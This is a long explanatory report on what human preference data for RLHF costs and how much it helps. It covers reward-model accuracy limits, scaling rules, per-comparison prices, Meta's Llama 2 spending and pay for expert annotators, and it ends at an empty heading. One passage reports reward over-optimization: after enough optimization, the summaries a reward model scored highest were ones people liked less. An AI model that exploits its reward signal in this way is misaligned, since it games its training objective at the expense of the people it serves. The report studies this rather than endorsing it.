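When people disagree about a pair, no reward model can agree with all of them. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences among AI-generated graphics, shows how this limits accuracy. Five designers judged each pair. A designer picked at random agrees with the majority 100% of the time when the split is 5–0, 80% when it is 4–1, and 60% when it is 3–2. Over the whole dataset, this agreement averaged 74.1%.

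A model can beat this average by always predicting the majority's choice, but close votes are hard to predict. The researchers therefore treat any accuracy above 78% as suspect, because test answers probably leaked into the training data. On a test like this, a lab whose reward model scored 77% could not genuinely raise the score to 80% by buying more preference data.

Stiennon's team was already close to such a limit in 2020, when its 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all the Reddit data, approached the accuracy of a single human. On news summaries, which it had never trained on, the model agreed with annotators 66.5% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

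The limit on accuracy differs from test to test, so scores from different tests are hard to compare. A Meta reward model scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness test but 80.0% on a Stanford dataset of Reddit preferences, probably in part because Meta's test has many near-ties.

### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better chatbot?

Meta's researchers argued that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the chatbot. Malik and colleagues tested this in two ways, and the results depended on how they used the reward model.

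In the first test, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model chose one, a method called best-of-N sampling. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers (1 would be a perfect correlation).

In the second test, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Most of the reward models raised that to about 60, whether their own accuracy was 50% or 68%. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they were built on a different base model from the language model being trained. The benchmarks don't include human ratings, so they could miss improvements that users would notice. Still, a lab with this mismatch would do better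 to fix it than to buy more comparisons.

Accuracy measures whether a reward model scores the better answer higher, but not by how much, which also matters for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) identifies how widely the scores vary as a reason more accurate reward models don't always produce stronger language models. If a reward model ranks ten answers perfectly but gives them nearly identical scores, the language model learns very slowly which to favor.

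More recent work has found that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested reward models that write out their reasoning before judging a piece of writing. These were more accurate than reward models that answered immediately, but the models trained with them usually wrote worse. Some partly trained reward models also worked better than fully trained ones. A model judged the final writing, so it is unclear whether human readers would agree.

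The most direct estimate of what extra comparisons buy comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They measured the quality of the selected answers instead of the reward model's accuracy, and derived a rule for the best achievable improvement:

$$\text{improvement} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Here M is the number of comparisons, and K measures how far the lab lets the language model move from its starting behavior. The rule treats training as picking the best of many random draws. If answer quality follows a bell curve, each tenfold increase in the number of draws raises the quality of the best answer by less than the one before. The best of 10 answers is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

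Aouad and colleagues checked the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that it fit closely, though a plain logarithm fit almost as well. On their curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons brings as much improvement as going from 10,000 to 300,000. The labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, not from people. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, the curve kept its shape but fit slightly less well. They didn't test full reinforcement learning. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) trained language models with RLHF and also found that additional data soon brought only limited gains.

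The rule also implies that comparisons and optimization have to grow together. If K is the smaller term, more comparisons don't help until the lab lets the model move further from its starting point. If log M is smaller, moving the model further doesn't help and can make its answers worse. Stiennon's team saw this with an early reward model. After enough optimization, the summaries it scored highest were ones people tended to like less.

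## What does one human comparison cost?

A lab probably pays a few dollars for an ordinary comparison of two chatbot answers. Published figures range from about 17 cents for a judgment of very short answers to more than $10 for a prompt, which may involve several comparisons. The leading labs don't appear to have published what they pay, so outsiders can only estimate the cost from its parts and check the result against the few figures that buyers and researchers have released.

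### Building the price from its parts

A lab's payment covers the annotator's time plus the vendor's costs and profit. The lab will also discard some of the comparisons it receives, which raises the cost of each one it keeps. Together, these give

$$\text{price per usable comparison} = \frac{w \times t \times r}{s \times y}$$

Here w is the annotator's hourly pay, t is the hours one judgment takes, r is the number of people who judge each pair, s is the share of the vendor's revenue that goes to annotators, and y is the share of comparisons the lab can use.

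If an annotator earns $18 an hour and spends five minutes on each comparison, the labor costs $1.50 per comparison. Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, and a vendor with the same split would bill the lab $2.25. If the lab can use 80% of the comparisons it receives, each usable one costs about $2.80.

Doubling any one of the pay, the time or the number of judges doubles the price, and so does halving either share. The inputs that vary most in practice therefore affect the price most. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

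| Input | Worked example | Cheaper case | More expensive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgment | 5 minutes | 2 minutes: $1.13 | 10 minutes: $5.63 |
| Judgments per pair | 1 | – | 3: $8.44 |
| Hourly pay | $18 | – | $45: $7.03 |
| Usable share | 80% | 95%: $2.37 | 50%: $4.50 |
| Annotators' share of vendor revenue | 2/3 | 80%: $2.34 | 50%: $3.75 |

These ranges are illustrative, but the high values for time, pay and repeat judgments have some basis. Google allowed its raters ten minutes per task, Katya's advertisement offered copywriting work from $45 an hour, and Stiennon's team at OpenAI tested majority verdicts from three annotators. The increases multiply, so using three people who each earn $45 an hour and spend ten minutes on a pair would bring the price to about $42.

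Even a vendor with no costs and no profit would lower the price by only a third, to about $1.90. A lab could save more by shortening the task. Cutting the time from five minutes to two reduces the price by 60%, but the whole saving disappears if hurried work lowers the usable share from 80% to 32%.

The formula leaves out the work of the lab's own staff, who have to write instructions, keep a model running for annotators to use, and check each delivery. If that takes $100,000 of staff time, it adds a dollar to each comparison in an order of 100,000, but only ten cents in an order of a million.

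### What the published prices count

The lowest figure, about 17 cents per judgment, comes from academic research. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) reported in *Peering Through Preferences* that they spent $1,000 on 6,000 human judgments. They paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $18 an hour to judge answers that averaged about 50 words. At that wage, $1,000 pays for about 56 hours of work, or about 33 seconds per judgment, and slightly less if the total includes Amazon's fees.

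Only 2,000 of those judgments were comparisons. Four people judged each of 500 pairs, and four people also rated each of 1,000 single answers on a scale from 1 to 7. If a comparison took twice as long as a rating, because there were two answers to read, the comparisons cost about 25 cents each and the ratings about 12 cents. The same bill then works out to 17 cents per judgment of either kind, 25 cents per comparison, or about a dollar per pair, because four people judged each pair.

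The cheaper ratings produced different data from the direct comparisons. When Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons, the two disagreed 58% of the time, including cases where one method produced a tie and the other a preference. They also considered their human dataset too small to train a reward model and too costly to expand, so their 17-cent figure comes from a small research sample.

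*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one human comparison costs $0.67. The Google team calculated this from the 2023 list price of Google Cloud's labeling service, which was $90 to $129 per 1,000 units, where one unit was 50 words of text to classify. A Reddit post and two summaries of it averaged 304 words, or about six units, which comes to $0.67 at the midpoint price of about 11 cents per unit. The low and high ends of the price range give $0.55 and $0.78. The team didn't pay this price itself, because it used preference datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had already released.

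Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of training annotators and any premium for experts. The price was also for classifying texts, which may be easier than comparing two summaries. If a careful comparison takes two minutes, $0.67 works out to a billed rate of only $20 an hour, and the annotator would earn about $13 of that after a vendor's one-third cut.

Lambert gives the most recent but least specific figure in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of his textbook. He writes that as of 2026 a single piece of human preference data costs around $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a language model's judgment costs less than a cent. He doesn't break the human price down by task, and a per-prompt price may cover several comparisons made in one conversation.

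Even a vendor's price list can leave the unit unclear. Lambert's *Futures of the data foundry business model* (Interconnects, 2024) reproduces a price quote from Scale AI, slightly altered to keep the buyer anonymous. It lists a price per example for each kind of work, from fairly cheap basic instructions to extremely expensive scientific reports. Lambert was not sure whether an example meant a whole conversation or a single response. For conversations as long as those in Meta's data, the difference could change the price per comparison by a factor of four.

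| Source | Date of price | Task | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 2023 | Judging answers of about 50 words, singly or in pairs | $0.17 per judgment | Money spent on a research sample |
| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | Choosing between two summaries, 304 words of reading | $0.67 per comparison | List price for text classification |
| Lambert | 2026 | Preference data in general | $1 or more per preference, sometimes over $10 per prompt | A former buyer's estimate |

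Websites that compare labeling companies also quote prices per label. A price without a task, a date and a unit could be for anything from tagging a photograph to judging a long conversation, so these figures are useful only as leads until a contract, a vendor's own price list or a buyer's account confirms them.

### Why prices differ so widely

Bansal's workers earned the same $18 an hour as the annotator in the worked example, so hourly pay explains none of the gap between 17 cents and $2.80. Most of the gap comes from time. Spending five minutes on a comparison instead of 33 seconds raises the cost from 17 cents to $1.50. The vendor's share then raises it to $2.25, and discarded comparisons bring it to $2.80.

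In *RLHF 201*, a January 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast, Lambert said that the cost of preference data rises roughly in line with the minutes each task takes, and that every extra button adds to it. For OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, for example, annotators ranked answers and also marked whether each one failed the task, made things up, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. In the worked example, one more minute of such questions adds 56 cents to each comparison, or about $800,000 for a dataset the size of Meta's.

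Length affects the price similarly. Bansal's workers read about 100 words of answers per comparison, while Lee's estimate assumes 304 words in total. In Meta's data, the average dialogue and the two answers to compare came to about 1,030 tokens, or roughly 775 words. At Google's list price, a comparison of that length would cost about $1.70. An annotator who has been in the conversation from the start doesn't need to reread it at every turn, but has to write the next message.

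Conversations and rankings can also lower the price per comparison by spreading the reading time over several judgments. For OpenAI's book summaries, asking for three comparisons per passage cut the average time per comparison from 4 minutes to 2.3. At the pay and shares in the worked example, that would lower the price from $2.25 to $1.29.

Rankings make the choice of unit even more important. Suppose an annotator takes half an hour to put nine answers in order. The ranking costs about $17 and contains 36 pairs, which works out to 47 cents per pair. If the buyer counts only the eight comparisons between adjacent answers, each one costs $2.11. If one vendor quotes a price per pair and another quotes a price per ranking, a buyer could easily choose the more expensive vendor by mistake.

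Quality checks cost money in two ways. Repeat judgments raise r. Taking the majority verdict of three annotators would have tripled Stiennon's labor bill and raised agreement by five points. Shared questions and test questions with known answers lower y, because the lab pays for answers that don't add a new comparison. If 15% of an annotator's questions repeat ones that others have answered, at most 85% can add new pairs.

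Labs' spending moved toward experts largely because difficult subjects need annotators who are scarce and expensive. Scarcity also slows delivery. In a July 2023 podcast episode about the Llama 2 paper, Lambert said vendors delivered code comparisons far more slowly than other comparisons because they had very few people who knew much about code. He thought this might be one reason Meta's model was weaker at programming.

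Large orders don't necessarily make comparisons much cheaper, because the vendor has to pay for new human work for each one. The vendor could spread that cost by selling the data more than once, but Lambert wrote in Interconnects that if he were buying, one of his first demands would be that the vendor sell none of his prompts to other customers.

### From one comparison to a contract

Labs buy comparisons in bulk under contracts. Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a fairly small contract, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. That would pay for about 220,000 comparisons at the $2.25 each billed in the worked example, or 100,000 at $5 each, which is about as many as Meta collected in a week for Llama 2.

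Getting a contract can be difficult. Vendors can organize only so many people, so they favor large budgets and well-known customers, and a new buyer may have to wait. Lambert suggests that newer vendors can find their first customers among the buyers Scale AI turns away. Vendors often discount the first batches to win over a training team, so the trial price may be lower than what the team pays later.

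The buyer and vendor then agree on detailed instructions, including how to handle unusual cases. Buyers have to book work on mathematics and code weeks ahead. A buyer who decides the data would be more useful a month later can't always postpone it, because the vendor has already assigned its annotators to other customers for that month. Lambert compares this to how AI labs schedule large jobs on their computing clusters.

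Deliveries start small and grow. The buyer reads samples from each batch, and the vendor adjusts the work based on the buyer's feedback. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course that buyers still throw out much of the first batches.

Keeping the first batches small reduces the number of unusable comparisons. Suppose a lab orders six weekly batches and can use half of the comparisons from the first two weeks and 90% of the rest. If all six batches are the same size, it keeps 77% of the comparisons. If the first two batches make up only 15% of the order, it keeps 84%. At $2.25 per delivered comparison, the cost of a usable one falls from $2.93 to $2.68.

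A team hopes to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week. With equal batches, it would have spent about $333,000 of the $500,000 by the end of week four, possibly before it had any evidence that the data helped. Smaller early batches also leave more of the money unspent while the team is still testing its instructions.

Lambert's team at Hugging Face bought preference data on a six-week schedule like this. According to Interconnects, the team wasn't well enough prepared for RLHF to get meaningful improvements on its evaluations, but in the final weeks it still had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in.

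On Latent Space, Lambert said that many of the pairs from Hugging Face consisted of two bad answers, and the team didn't know whether it could use them. He blamed the rush to carry out the contract, and guessed that companies like OpenAI had learned to collect almost entirely pairs of good answers. In his textbook, he is now more optimistic, writing that a model can learn from a well-labeled pair even when both answers are wrong, as long as one is better than the other. The share of usable pairs therefore depends partly on how a team trains its model, so two buyers could get different value from the same delivery.

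Vendors sometimes fail to deliver what they promised. Lambert says he has heard of several customers who received their data only after threatening legal or financial action. He doesn't name the companies or say how much money was involved, so it is hard to tell how common such disputes are.

Even good comparisons can go unused. Lambert said on Latent Space that a first batch isn't very useful for training once a team has its fifth. If a lab spends $10 million on comparisons and doesn't use $3 million worth to train the final model, the effective price of each comparison it uses rises by 43%. That $3 million isn't all lost, because the lab learns from early batches which instructions confuse annotators and which abilities its model lacks, and can use both lessons to improve later batches. Lambert puts "wasted" in quotation marks and calls such spending a cost of doing business.

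### What did Meta pay for Llama 2's comparisons?

Meta published the size of its dataset, 1,418,091 comparisons, but not what it paid for them. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that the data cost $6–10 million, which would be about $4.20 to $7.10 per comparison.

Lambert's first estimate was much higher. In the July 2023 episode on *Llama 2*, he scaled the price of Hugging Face's small trial contract up to the size of Meta's dataset and got $20 million or more, which the host quoted as $25 million. Lambert said the cost could be higher still, depending on how many extra labels Meta collected. He was more confident about the order of magnitude, around $10 million, partly because he had heard rumors of similar spending on ChatGPT.

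Six months later, he told Latent Space that the $20 million figure was four times too high because he had confused prompts with comparisons. That figure works out to about $14 for each of Meta's comparisons. If $14 was instead the price of a whole conversation with four comparisons, each comparison cost $3.50. He guessed that Meta's comparisons came from about 400,000 prompts, which would put the total between $5 million and $6 million.

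Lambert nevertheless gave $6–8 million as a safe estimate, "if not more", because Meta had probably bought other data too and discarded some of what it received. In his article soon afterwards, he widened the range to $6–10 million and applied it to the reported comparisons alone. He attributed the number to the July 2023 episode, although the estimate in that episode was at least twice as high. He also gave a slightly different basis for it, "known public contracts" rather than the Hugging Face trial.

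If there were 400,000 conversations, the estimated $6–10 million comes to $15–25 per conversation, which fits his 2026 statement that human data can cost more than $10 per prompt. This isn't independent confirmation, though, because both figures come from him and may reflect the same contracts.

The hourly rate implied by the estimate provides a rough check on it. At two minutes per comparison, Meta's annotators would have worked about 47,000 hours and the lab would have paid $127 to $212 an hour, which seems far too much for general conversation. At ten minutes, the total is about 236,000 hours and the billed rate is $25 to $42 an hour, which is much more believable. The estimate therefore makes most sense if writing a message, reading two answers and judging them took well over two minutes.

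Other methods give lower totals for Meta's bill. It would be about $4 million at the worked example's $2.80 per comparison, or about $2.4 million at Google's list price, adjusted for length. But Google's price covers only classification, while Meta's annotators also had to hold the conversation and say how strongly they preferred an answer. Meta probably spent several million dollars, but the evidence is too weak to choose between $4 million and $10 million.

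Meta may have paid a higher or lower rate than the one in the trial contract. If Hugging Face received an introductory discount, its price was lower than what an established customer would pay. But Meta's order was far larger, so it may have negotiated a better rate. It is also unclear which vendor's prices apply, since Lambert noted that both Scale AI and Surge AI seemed to be claiming part of the work.

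Later figures from Lambert are larger because they cover more. In a September 2024 Interconnects article, he mentions "$10 million-plus" in data costs for fine-tuning, the training that turns a basic language model into an assistant. That figure isn't specific to Llama 2, and it follows a discussion of written instructions and evaluations as well as preferences, so dividing it by Meta's 1.4 million comparisons wouldn't give a meaningful price per comparison.

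Interconnects' *The state of post training 2025* estimates that Llama 2's post-training, the work done after the basic language model was ready, cost about $10–20 million in total. This includes staff, safety work, written answers and other costs as well as comparisons, so it is compatible with $6–10 million for the comparisons alone. The article estimates more than $50 million for Llama 3.1, released a year later, even though it assumes a similar amount of preference data. It also lists a post-training staff of about 200, so the higher total doesn't show that the price of a comparison rose.

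## What does an hour of expert time cost, and why did labs move to experts?

Platforms that recruit math and science specialists in the United States typically advertise about $90 an hour in late 2026. A lab probably pays about $135 for that hour, including the vendor's share. The advertised rate reaches $400 for some lawyers. Five years earlier, OpenAI was buying labels at $12.50 an hour from a firm whose Kenyan workers took home $2 or less. As models improved, they made fewer mistakes that non-experts could spot, so labs began paying experts to find the rest.

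### The workforce of 2021 and 2022

In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME, Perrigo (2023) described three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, that OpenAI signed in late 2021 with Sama, an outsourcing firm, though Sama ended the work early. Around three dozen workers in Kenya read and labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence so that OpenAI could train a detector for such text. The most junior workers earned at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and the analysts who checked their work earned up to $2. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the material had scarred them mentally.

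Sama disputed parts of this account, saying that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax and that the $12.50 also covered its infrastructure, team leaders and quality checks. Workers described a quota of 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama said it asked for 70. At $12.50 an hour, a shift cost OpenAI $112.50, so each labeled passage cost 45 to 75 cents by the workers' account and about $1.60 by Sama's.

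These labels sorted text into categories, so they were not comparisons. A separate group of roughly 40 contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. Ouyang and colleagues chose them for how well they recognized sensitive content, how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings and how carefully they answered delicate prompts. The screening did not test knowledge of a subject such as law or chemistry.

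Even so, these contractors were well educated. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 17 had a university degree and seven of those had a master's, though none had a doctorate. Labs were therefore already hiring educated people, but for their general good judgment. They later began hiring people for their knowledge of a particular field.

### Why did labs start hiring by field?

Labs began moving to experts because their models made factual errors. Francis Pedraza, founder of the vendor Invisible Technologies, said OpenAI approached his company in spring 2022 because an early version of ChatGPT made things up, according to Reuters' *If your AI seems smarter, it's thanks to smarter human trainers* (2024). By September 2024, more than 1,000 of Invisible's contractors worked for OpenAI. The company hired people with relevant degrees for each project, on subjects ranging from Swedish history to financial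 modeling.

Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told Reuters that a year earlier his company "could get away with hiring undergraduates" to teach its models. By 2024 it was using licensed physicians, financial analysts and accountants. At the time, Invisible paid up to $40 an hour and Outlier up to $50, while Labelbox paid from $15 for basic topics to $200 for subjects such as quantum physics.

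Public datasets show both ways of recruiting. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that the makers of MultiPref, an open preference dataset, qualified annotators based on whether they had a bachelor's or graduate degree. The 189 annotators, recruited through the research platform Prolific, labeled an average of 225 examples each. HelpSteer2, from the same year, used about 1,000 US crowdworkers from Scale AI, who averaged 75 each.

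Labs moved to experts because a comparison helps train a reward model only if the annotator can tell which answer is better. Any careful reader could see when an early chatbot wandered off the subject or ignored half the request. But suppose two answers to a tax question are equally fluent, and one relies on a rule that no longer applies. An accountant can tell which is better, but someone without that knowledge sees a tie or picks the answer that sounds more confident. If many annotators pick the confident answer, the reward model learns to favor confidence, and more comparisons of the same kind reinforce the mistake.

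Dzieza's feature, which 凤凰网 carried, describes a similar worry in the industry, that chatbots trained on people's ratings had become very good at sounding intelligent but weren't reliable enough for much practical work.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) gives examples of errors that a non-specialist would probably miss. Its researchers asked experts to check a model's answers to questions about scholarly papers. When asked to compare older and newer studies, the model offered generic contrasts and missed the central methodological advance in the paper it was asked about. Five experts were concerned about statements that sounded plausible but were wrong, and would mislead readers outside the field.

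### Do experts judge better than crowds?

*Style Over Substance* (2023) provides the most direct test, because the researchers knew which answers contained errors. Crowdworkers and experts compared answers for accuracy, and the researchers turned their choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The crowdworkers gave short, correct answers a rating of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors a rating of 955, which means they would prefer the correct answer just over 51% of the time. The experts were good at finding the factual errors, though they missed some. Neither group was good at noticing spelling or grammar mistakes.

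Experts and crowds can also disagree because they apply different standards. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared their ratings of supportive conversations using kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa between crowdworkers and experts ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. The researchers suggest that crowdworkers gave speakers credit for good intentions, while experts applied formal definitions of empathy from their training. The crowdworkers weren't necessarily wrong, and their reactions may be the better guide if a lab wants a chatbot that ordinary people find comforting.

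Asking more non-experts helps, but sometimes not enough to match experts. *PO-EMO* (2020), a study of emotions in poetry, combined the labels of up to ten crowdworkers and compared the results with experts' labels. Agreement with the experts rose with each added worker, but with ten it averaged only 0.24 on the kappa scale, compared with 0.70 among the experts. Part of that gap comes from training, since the researchers supervised the experts closely and could not do the same for the crowdworkers.

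Training and instructions matter for experts too. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images and text, used expert annotators recruited through Surge AI and collected three judgments for each example. At first, 63% of comparisons had no contradictory judgments. After the researchers improved the instructions, the figure rose to 75%. A lab that pays expert rates but gives vague instructions can therefore lose a good part of the value of the experts' work.

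High agreement among annotators doesn't prove expertise, because they can agree by all seeing the right answer or by all missing the same error. OpenAI hired a second group of annotators for InstructGPT without screening them, and they agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group.

The expert's advantage also depends on how good the models are. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how models and human specialists assessed research papers on microbes and cancer. A human evaluator found four errors in how the papers presented their results. Only two models found any of those four, and each found one, a miscalculated percentage. But three models found errors that the human had missed, and GPT-5 found three such errors. The models tested date from 2025, and stronger ones have come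 out since.

When experts and models in the same study listed the papers' limitations, the experts tended to differ from one another, while the models mostly repeated one another. A second expert may therefore add more than a second model, but one expert's list is not a complete answer key.

The evidence supports the labs' reasoning where answers can contain factual errors that take knowledge to detect. It is much weaker for tone, empathy and style. These studies also measure people's judgments, not the quality of models trained on them, so they don't show how much a chatbot improves when a lab replaces crowdworkers with experts.

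### What platforms advertised in December 2026

*The AI Training Rate Card*, published by AITraining.jobs, is the broadest source on current pay. The website checks the public job boards of AI training platforms every hour and recalculates each platform's median advertised rate daily. The edition computed on December 5, 2026 covers the preceding 28 days and includes 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate.

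Among roles open to US residents, the median for math and science was $90 an hour. The platforms differed, with medians of $37 at Invisible, $75 at Handshake AI, $90 at micro1 and $114 at AfterQuery. Red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into unsafe behavior, also had a median of $90. The widest gap between platforms was in law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI's median was 12.5 times that of Volga Partners.

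| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance together, roles open to US residents | $24 (Volga Partners) | $300 (Surge AI) | Not stated |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) | 15 |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) | 17 |
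| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) | 18 |

Surge AI's $300 figure looks high compared with the others. The highest platform median for medicine, law or finance alone is $180. Those separate figures may be lower because they include roles outside the United States, or the $300 may be based on only a few listings. Either way, $300 is a poor guide to what a typical doctor or lawyer can expect.

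Location explains part of the spread in pay. When the rate card includes roles in every country, the lowest median in law, medicine and finance falls to $12 an hour, at Welo Data, one twenty-fifth of Surge AI's median. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertises more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Some of that gap may reflect differences in seniority, since a category such as finance can cover both bookkeepers and investment bankers.

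Most of the work pays less than the fields that make headlines. The median of 3,262 advertised rates, covering all kinds of work in all countries, is $50 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). The median for coding is $60, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026).

News reports tend to quote the highest rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), a summary of an October Bloomberg article, mentions offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physics specialists and up to $120 for software engineers. An undated Fast Company Middle East article cites Mercor ads offering $90 to $120 for legal experts and $160 to $185 for general practitioners in Ireland, but also $20 to $60 for a bilingual marketing expert.

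### How far can the advertised rates be trusted?

A median of advertised rates describes job listings, not people or hours worked. A listing that hires one cardiologist can count as much as one that hires 500 writers. Some listings give no rate, including 54 of the 350 coding roles. Others give a wide range. On AITraining.jobs, the platform micro1's listing for *Independent Consultant/Entrepreneur, Sales, Marketing & Business Strategy (Domain Expert)* offers $40 to $120, and the site uses the midpoint, $80, to compare it with other roles. Listings can also be old, and one coding role at $50 an hour had been up for nine months.

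AITraining.jobs may earn a commission when someone signs up through some of its links, so it benefits if the work looks attractive. Its rates come from the platforms, which also want applicants. Mercor's own guide, *AI Trainer Salary* (2026), reports lower pay, with AI trainers averaging $31 an hour in early 2026 and only the top tenth earning $100 or more.

Surveys of workers show even lower pay. The Communications Workers of America, a US labor union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The workers reported a median of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they received pay for that time. Three unpaid hours a week would lower the effective wage to $13.60, and eight would lower it to $11.75.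 The survey covers data work in general, including rating search results, so it better reflects pay at the bottom of the market than pay for specialists.

Specialists' hours are irregular too. Mercor's 30,000 contractors share more than $4 million a day, according to the New York Times article in The Star. That is about $133 each, enough for an hour and a half at $90 an hour or eight hours at about $17. If 30,000 is the number who work in a week, as Mercor told Dzieza, they average about $930 a week, or just over ten hours at $90. The typical contractor either works part-time or earns much less than the best advertised rates.

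Pay can also fall after someone has accepted a job. Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed at Mercor said that as a project went on, the requirements grew, the time allowed for each task shrank and the pay dropped. Katya's third project was almost the same as her first, but she also had to write questions that the model would get wrong, and she earned $8 an hour less. A retail specialist's time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. At an advertised $60 an hour, someone who still needs five hours for a task but is paid for three and a half earns $42 an hour.

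Some workers hide the extra time. Chris, a television writer Dzieza interviewed, turned off the monitoring software while he read instructions and kept working without pay when he ran over the limit. The retail specialist turned off the software and asked chatbots to help write the questions. Unpaid work makes the data look cheaper to a lab than it is to produce.

Remote workers in Europe and the United States also often go unpaid for training, meetings and breaks, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. One worker spent two hours preparing for a project that never started.

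### What the lab pays for the hour

The billed rate is the pay rate divided by the annotators' share of the vendor's revenue, as in the price formula for a comparison. Mercor's contractors receive about two-thirds of its revenue, so $100 of pay becomes about $150 on the lab's bill. This can be checked against Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work. 茄子 reports that the margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If contractors' pay were the only direct cost, the bill for $100 of pay would have been $137 in 2025 and $149 in the second quarter of 2026. Any other direct costs would make these figures higher.

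Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. By the same calculation, labs would pay $185 in 2027 and $227 in 2030 for every $100 that experts receive. But Mercor attributes the expected rise partly to a change in what it sells, so the markup on an ordinary hour of expert work may not be that large. The two-thirds share is also an average over all of Mercor's projects, and other vendors may keep more or less.

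Sama's percentage markup was far larger than Mercor's, since OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because take-home pay is after tax and Sama's rate also covered salaried supervisors and office space. A vendor can earn more per hour on a smaller percentage markup when the labor is expensive. After paying an expert $100, Mercor keeps about $50 to cover its other costs and profit, four times Sama's entire hourly rate.

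The table shows the cost of a 30-minute expert comparison at several pay rates, alongside the five-minute comparison from the earlier worked example. The half hour is an assumption, meant to allow time to read two long technical answers and check their claims.

| Annotator | Pay per hour | Billed per hour | Time | Billed per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | $18 | $27 | 5 minutes | $2.25 |
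| Law, medicine or finance, lowest US-open platform median | $24 | $36 | 30 minutes | $18 |
| Math or science, US-open median | $90 | $135 | 30 minutes | $67.50 |
| Law, medicine or finance, highest US-open platform median | $300 | $450 | 30 minutes | $225 |
| Civil rights attorney, top advertised rate | $400 | $600 | 30 minutes | $300 |

The math or science comparison costs 30 times as much as the crowdworker's because the specialist earns five times as much per hour and spends six times as long on it. A $500,000 contract that would buy about 220,000 ordinary comparisons would buy about 7,400 math or science comparisons. At that price, a dataset the size of Llama 2's would cost about $96 million.

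The hourly rates behind these prices are plausible for small research orders. *Multimodal RewardBench* paid $250 an hour for its annotators, including those who judged general questions, though it isn't clear whether that was the pay rate or the billed rate. At $250 an hour, even a five-minute judgment costs about $21, and three judgments per example cost about $62.

### When is one expert worth 30 crowdworkers?

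A lab could spend the same $67.50 on 30 crowdworkers and take the majority vote. Suppose an expert picks the better answer 85% of the time. The number of crowdworkers needed to match that depends on how often each one is right, assuming their mistakes are independent.

| How often one crowdworker is right | Votes needed to reach 85% | Cost at $2.25 per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | $16 |
| 65% | 11 | $25 |
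| 60% | 27 | $61 |
| 55% | 107 | $241 |

On these assumptions, an expert is better value than a group of crowdworkers only when a single crowdworker is right less than about 60% of the time. A small group of crowdworkers is much cheaper for everyday requests, where most people can recognize the better answer. On technical questions, crowdworkers' accuracy can fall so low that no realistic number of votes would help. At just over 51%, the rate implied by the crowd's ratings in *Style Over Substance*, a lab would need roughly 2,000 votes per pair of answers.

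People without specialist knowledge tend to make the same mistakes, such as trusting a confident tone, so their votes are less independent than the calculation assumes. If most of them prefer the wrong answer, adding votes makes a wrong majority more likely. The case for experts on difficult questions is therefore stronger than the table suggests. Because expert hours are expensive, labs also have a reason to get more from each one, for example by asking the expert to write a rubric that can grade many answers instead of judging a single pair.

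## How much do labs spend on human data in a year?

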